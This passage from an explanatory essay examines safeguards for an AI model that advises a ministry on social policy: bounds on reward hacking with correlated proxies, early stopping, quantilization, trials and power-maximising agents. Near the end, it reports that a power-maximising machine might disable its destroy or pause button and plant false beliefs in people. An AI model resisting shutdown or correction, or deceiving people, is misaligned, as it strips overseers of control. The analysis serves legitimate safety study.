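gain in score per unit of change in behaviour < sin θ × the largest possible gain

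If θ is 30 degrees, it should stop once the score rises at less than half its fastest rate.

In about 30,000 simulated cases, full optimization made the true value fall from its peak 19.3% of the time. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the type of environment, because it stops as soon as further optimization might lower performance on any goal within the angle θ.

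The rule fails if the designer underestimates θ. In the worst case, the machine then does as much damage as it would with no rule. If we treat a correlation of 0.42 as the cosine of the angle, θ is about 65 degrees, and the machine must stop once the score rises at less than 91% of its fastest rate. That allows very little optimization. The real angle could be even larger, because the correlation comes from ordinary cases, while the angle depends on everything the machine could do.

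Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related guarantee, building on work by Laidlaw and colleagues. If scores correlate with true values at *r* in ordinary behaviour, and both are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ *r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *g*²)

Here *g* is the gain in average score, and χ² measures how far the machine's choices differ from ordinary ones. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/*q* − 1. With *r* = 0.42, *q* = 0.01 and normally distributed scores, the formula allows a loss as large as 7.6 standard deviations. If the errors were also normally distributed, there would be a gain of 1.12 standard deviations.

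A gentler method does much better in the worst case. Suppose the machine makes an option that scores *s* standard deviations above average 1 + 0.2*s* times as likely as usual, so one that scores 1 becomes 20% more likely. The true gain is exactly 0.2 × *r*, or 0.084 standard deviations, whatever pattern the errors follow, provided that the correlation holds across the ordinary options and no option scores more than five standard deviations below average. Human-level accuracy is therefore enough to guarantee a small improvement from a slight shift toward higher-scoring options.

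Developers can also find the stopping point by experiment. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) adjust how many answers a system chooses from, using examples whose true value they know. They argue that true value changes direction at most once as the number of answers grows, but it could rise, fall and rise again if the few highest-scoring answers are good and those just below them are bad. The method also needs true values, which a ministry can get only by finding out how policies turned out.

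### Guaranteeing a nearly optimal policy

The ministry might prefer a guarantee that its assistant's decisions are close to the best possible. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, call a policy "probably approximately aligned" if, in any given situation,

*W*(policy) ≥ *W*(best policy) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

*W* is society's expected well-being, added up over the future with later years counting for less. Well-being here means how well people's preferences are fulfilled, which they report as utilities on a limited scale.

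To choose an action, the machine uses a world model to predict what each action would lead to. It simulates possible outcomes, asks a random sample of people how satisfied they would be with each, and combines their answers. It repeats this for several steps ahead and takes the action with the highest estimate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer proved that such a policy exists if the world model is accurate enough for every action in every situation.

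The required accuracy is extreme. Suppose the ministry will accept a shortfall of 10% of the whole range of *W*, and each year counts γ times as much as the one before. By their formula, the world model's error in predicting an event with a 50% chance must be below about

2.5 × (1 − γ)² percentage points

If only the next year counts, γ is 0 and an error of 2.5 points is acceptable. If γ is 0.95, the limit is about 0.006 points. By the sample-size formulas, the ministry would then have to simulate billions of outcomes for each action and ask nearly everyone affected about them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a better method might need less. But Berdoz and Wattenhofer think it unlikely that such policies could be the main tool for social decisions.

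A weaker proposed safeguard can supervise any other system. It blocks an action unless the estimated future well-being exceeds a threshold by a safety margin. This protects against actions that might please people now but leave society in a state from which no later policy could recover. The margin grows as the world model gets worse, so with a poor model the safeguard blocks almost every action.

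Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that nobody can measure a world model's accuracy exactly without already knowing how the world works, and that combining people's utilities requires a view about how far those utilities can be measured and compared. They also acknowledge assuming that people's preferences don't change and that people can observe and evaluate the entire state of society. People's ability to evaluate whole societies is especially doubtful, since healthy people badly misjudge life on dialysis even when they read a description of it.

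A more limited guarantee caps the chance of harm. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) proposes a way to learn from data whom to treat, with a chosen limit on the chance that a person ends up worse off than without treatment. It covers outcomes with two possible values, such as having a job or not. If the ministry set the limit at 5% for three million people, an average of up to 150,000 could still end up worse off. The guarantee also doesn't ensure any benefit, because the ministry could meet it by treating a random 5% of people.

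### When is it worth asking?

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask, which worked much better than imagining the answer in the experiment with couples. But questions take time, and an answer is useful only if it might change the decision. Economists calculate the value of perfect information as

average value of the best choice once the facts are known − value of the best choice now

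Suppose the woman's dull job would be worth 6. Her assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that retraining would suit her and be worth 8, and a 40% chance that it wouldn't and would be worth 4. Retraining is therefore worth 6.4 on average, so the assistant would recommend it. The table shows what the assistant gains by first asking her whether retraining would suit her.

| Chance that her answer is right | Average value of the choice | Value of asking |
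|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 6.4 | 0.0 |

People comparing two of their own future days would pick the better one about 60% of the time. If her answer is only that reliable, retraining is still no worse than the job even when she says "no", so asking her doesn't help. The assistant should therefore ask more about things she already knows, such as whether she can afford a year without pay, than about how she will feel.

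Some facts about a person's well-being can come only from that person. *Personalizing Value in Cancer Care* points out that nerve damage from treatment may affect a concert pianist very differently from a theoretical physicist. Asking the patient one question would reveal this difference, which an average over patients would miss.

By the same reasoning, research isn't worth doing for the sake of a decision if it costs more than resolving all uncertainty about that decision would be worth. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* evaluated a programme to improve new students' health. Resolving all uncertainty about whether to develop and run it was worth £39 per person, or about £18 million for everyone who started university in the UK in 2012. Resolving all uncertainty about whether to roll it out was worth only £1.71 per person.

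### Trying a policy and measuring the result

A reversible trial goes further than a question because people report on what has happened to them. Suppose the ministry randomly assigns 2,000 unemployed people to either the current policy or a new one for six months, half to each. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2.2, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

2.2 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.1 points

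The trial would therefore almost certainly detect a loss of half a point. If the new policy is harmful, 1,000 people in the trial are harmed for 26 weeks, or 26,000 person-weeks. Introducing it for three million people and taking two years to reverse it would cause 312 million person-weeks of harm, 12,000 times as much.

Trials also allow the welfare model to be less accurate, because it only has to pick out policies worth testing. In the earlier case with 100,000 options and a correlation of 0.42, accurately testing the ten highest-scoring policies and adopting the best would raise the average gain from 1.84 standard deviations to about 3.1. Without trials, the model would need a correlation of about 0.7 to do as well.

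Reports can also help with irreversible decisions if other people have already made them. *Use of large-scale HRQoL datasets to generate individualised predictions* describes using patients' reports of their health to predict how a new patient would benefit from surgery. The operation is permanent for each patient, but the predictions draw on reports from people who have already had it. The predictions still depend on whose values researchers use to turn answers about health into a single score.

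A six-month trial can't measure effects on people's later careers, or effects that appear only when everyone takes part. A trial also shouldn't include anything that might cause permanent harm, so the assistant needs some idea of the risks before the trial starts.

### Leaving the choice to the person

A machine could also avoid estimating well-being altogether and try to increase what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that it consider many goals a person might have, without guessing which ones the person actually has. It estimates the person's chance of achieving each goal if they pursued it. In its simplest form,

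power = log₂(sum of the squared chances)

If the woman can definitely have either the job or the course, the sum of the squared chances is 2 and her power is 1 bit. If each choice is a coin toss between two outcomes, she has four possible outcomes, each with a chance of one half, so the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1 and her power is 0 bits. Squaring the chances makes the machine give more weight to options people can rely on.

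The machine then combines everyone's power in a way that favours those with little. For example, it would never take away someone's last choice between two options to give more options to a person who already has at least two. This matters because helping one person can weaken another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that simulated assistants trained only to increase their user's power can reduce a bystander's.

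Heitzig and Potham also have the machine favour high-scoring actions without always taking the top one, in case the measure omits some important part of power. They expect it to ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one simple model, where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying. In all five training runs of a small simulation, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without being told where the person wanted to go.

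For the ministry, such a machine would probably favour cash over a compulsory course of the same value, since people can use cash for many purposes. It wouldn't need to estimate how satisfied either would make them, but it would need an accurate model of what people can achieve, how they make decisions and what they expect others to do.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the proposal has worrying side effects. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed, and it might even disable a pause button if it estimated that its help was very valuable. A machine that overestimated its own usefulness could then prevent people from correcting that mistake.

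A more basic objection is that people can choose badly. A healthy man may refuse dialysis because he wrongly expects to be miserable, and more power to refuse wouldn't help him. The machine allows for some mistakes. For instance, it would provide the means of self-harm only if it estimated that the person was rational enough and very unlikely to use them for self-harm. But making that estimate requires some of the knowledge about people that the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

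Some people can't choose at all. For a baby, the machine could protect the power to choose later, which would favour good health and education. But a dying patient who will never regain consciousness has no future choices to protect. If the patient could still feel pain, relieving it would barely affect their power to choose. Someone would have to estimate the patient's well-being, with the same limited accuracy.

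### What helps when everyone makes the same mistake?

Suppose a compulsory job scheme would lower life satisfaction by 1 point, but the assistant, the officials and the public all expect it to raise satisfaction by 1 point. The table shows how much each safeguard would help.

| Safeguard | Effect on random errors | Effect on this shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking unreliable scores | Makes the estimates less optimistic | Little, unless the optimizer knows about the bias |
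| Quantilization | Limits the harm from choosing overrated options | Limits how much more often the scheme is chosen than under the officials |
| Early stopping | Stops before the true value falls | Works only if θ allows for the shared bias |
| Probably approximately aligned policies | Average out differences between respondents | None, because more respondents only make the wrong answer more precise |
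| Asking people in advance | Reveals individual needs | Little, because they expect the scheme to help |
| A trial with follow-up reports | Measures the average effect | Reveals the loss, if the reports are sound |
| Leaving the choice to the person | Lets people use what they know about themselves | Many join by mistake, but they can leave |

Quantilization helps only if officials rarely propose such schemes. With *q* = 0.01, the chance of choosing one is at most 10% if they make up one in a thousand proposals, but if they make up one in ten, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Early stopping would also be unreliable if θ were estimated from public opinion, since the assistant and the public would agree.

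Trials are more useful here because people report on a scheme they have lived under instead of one they have to imagine. Their reports can still share a bias, for instance if the scheme teaches people to expect less from life. The ministry could also make the scheme voluntary and count how many people leave. That would give it some evidence from people's behavior as well as their reports, and anyone who was worse off could leave before the results came in.
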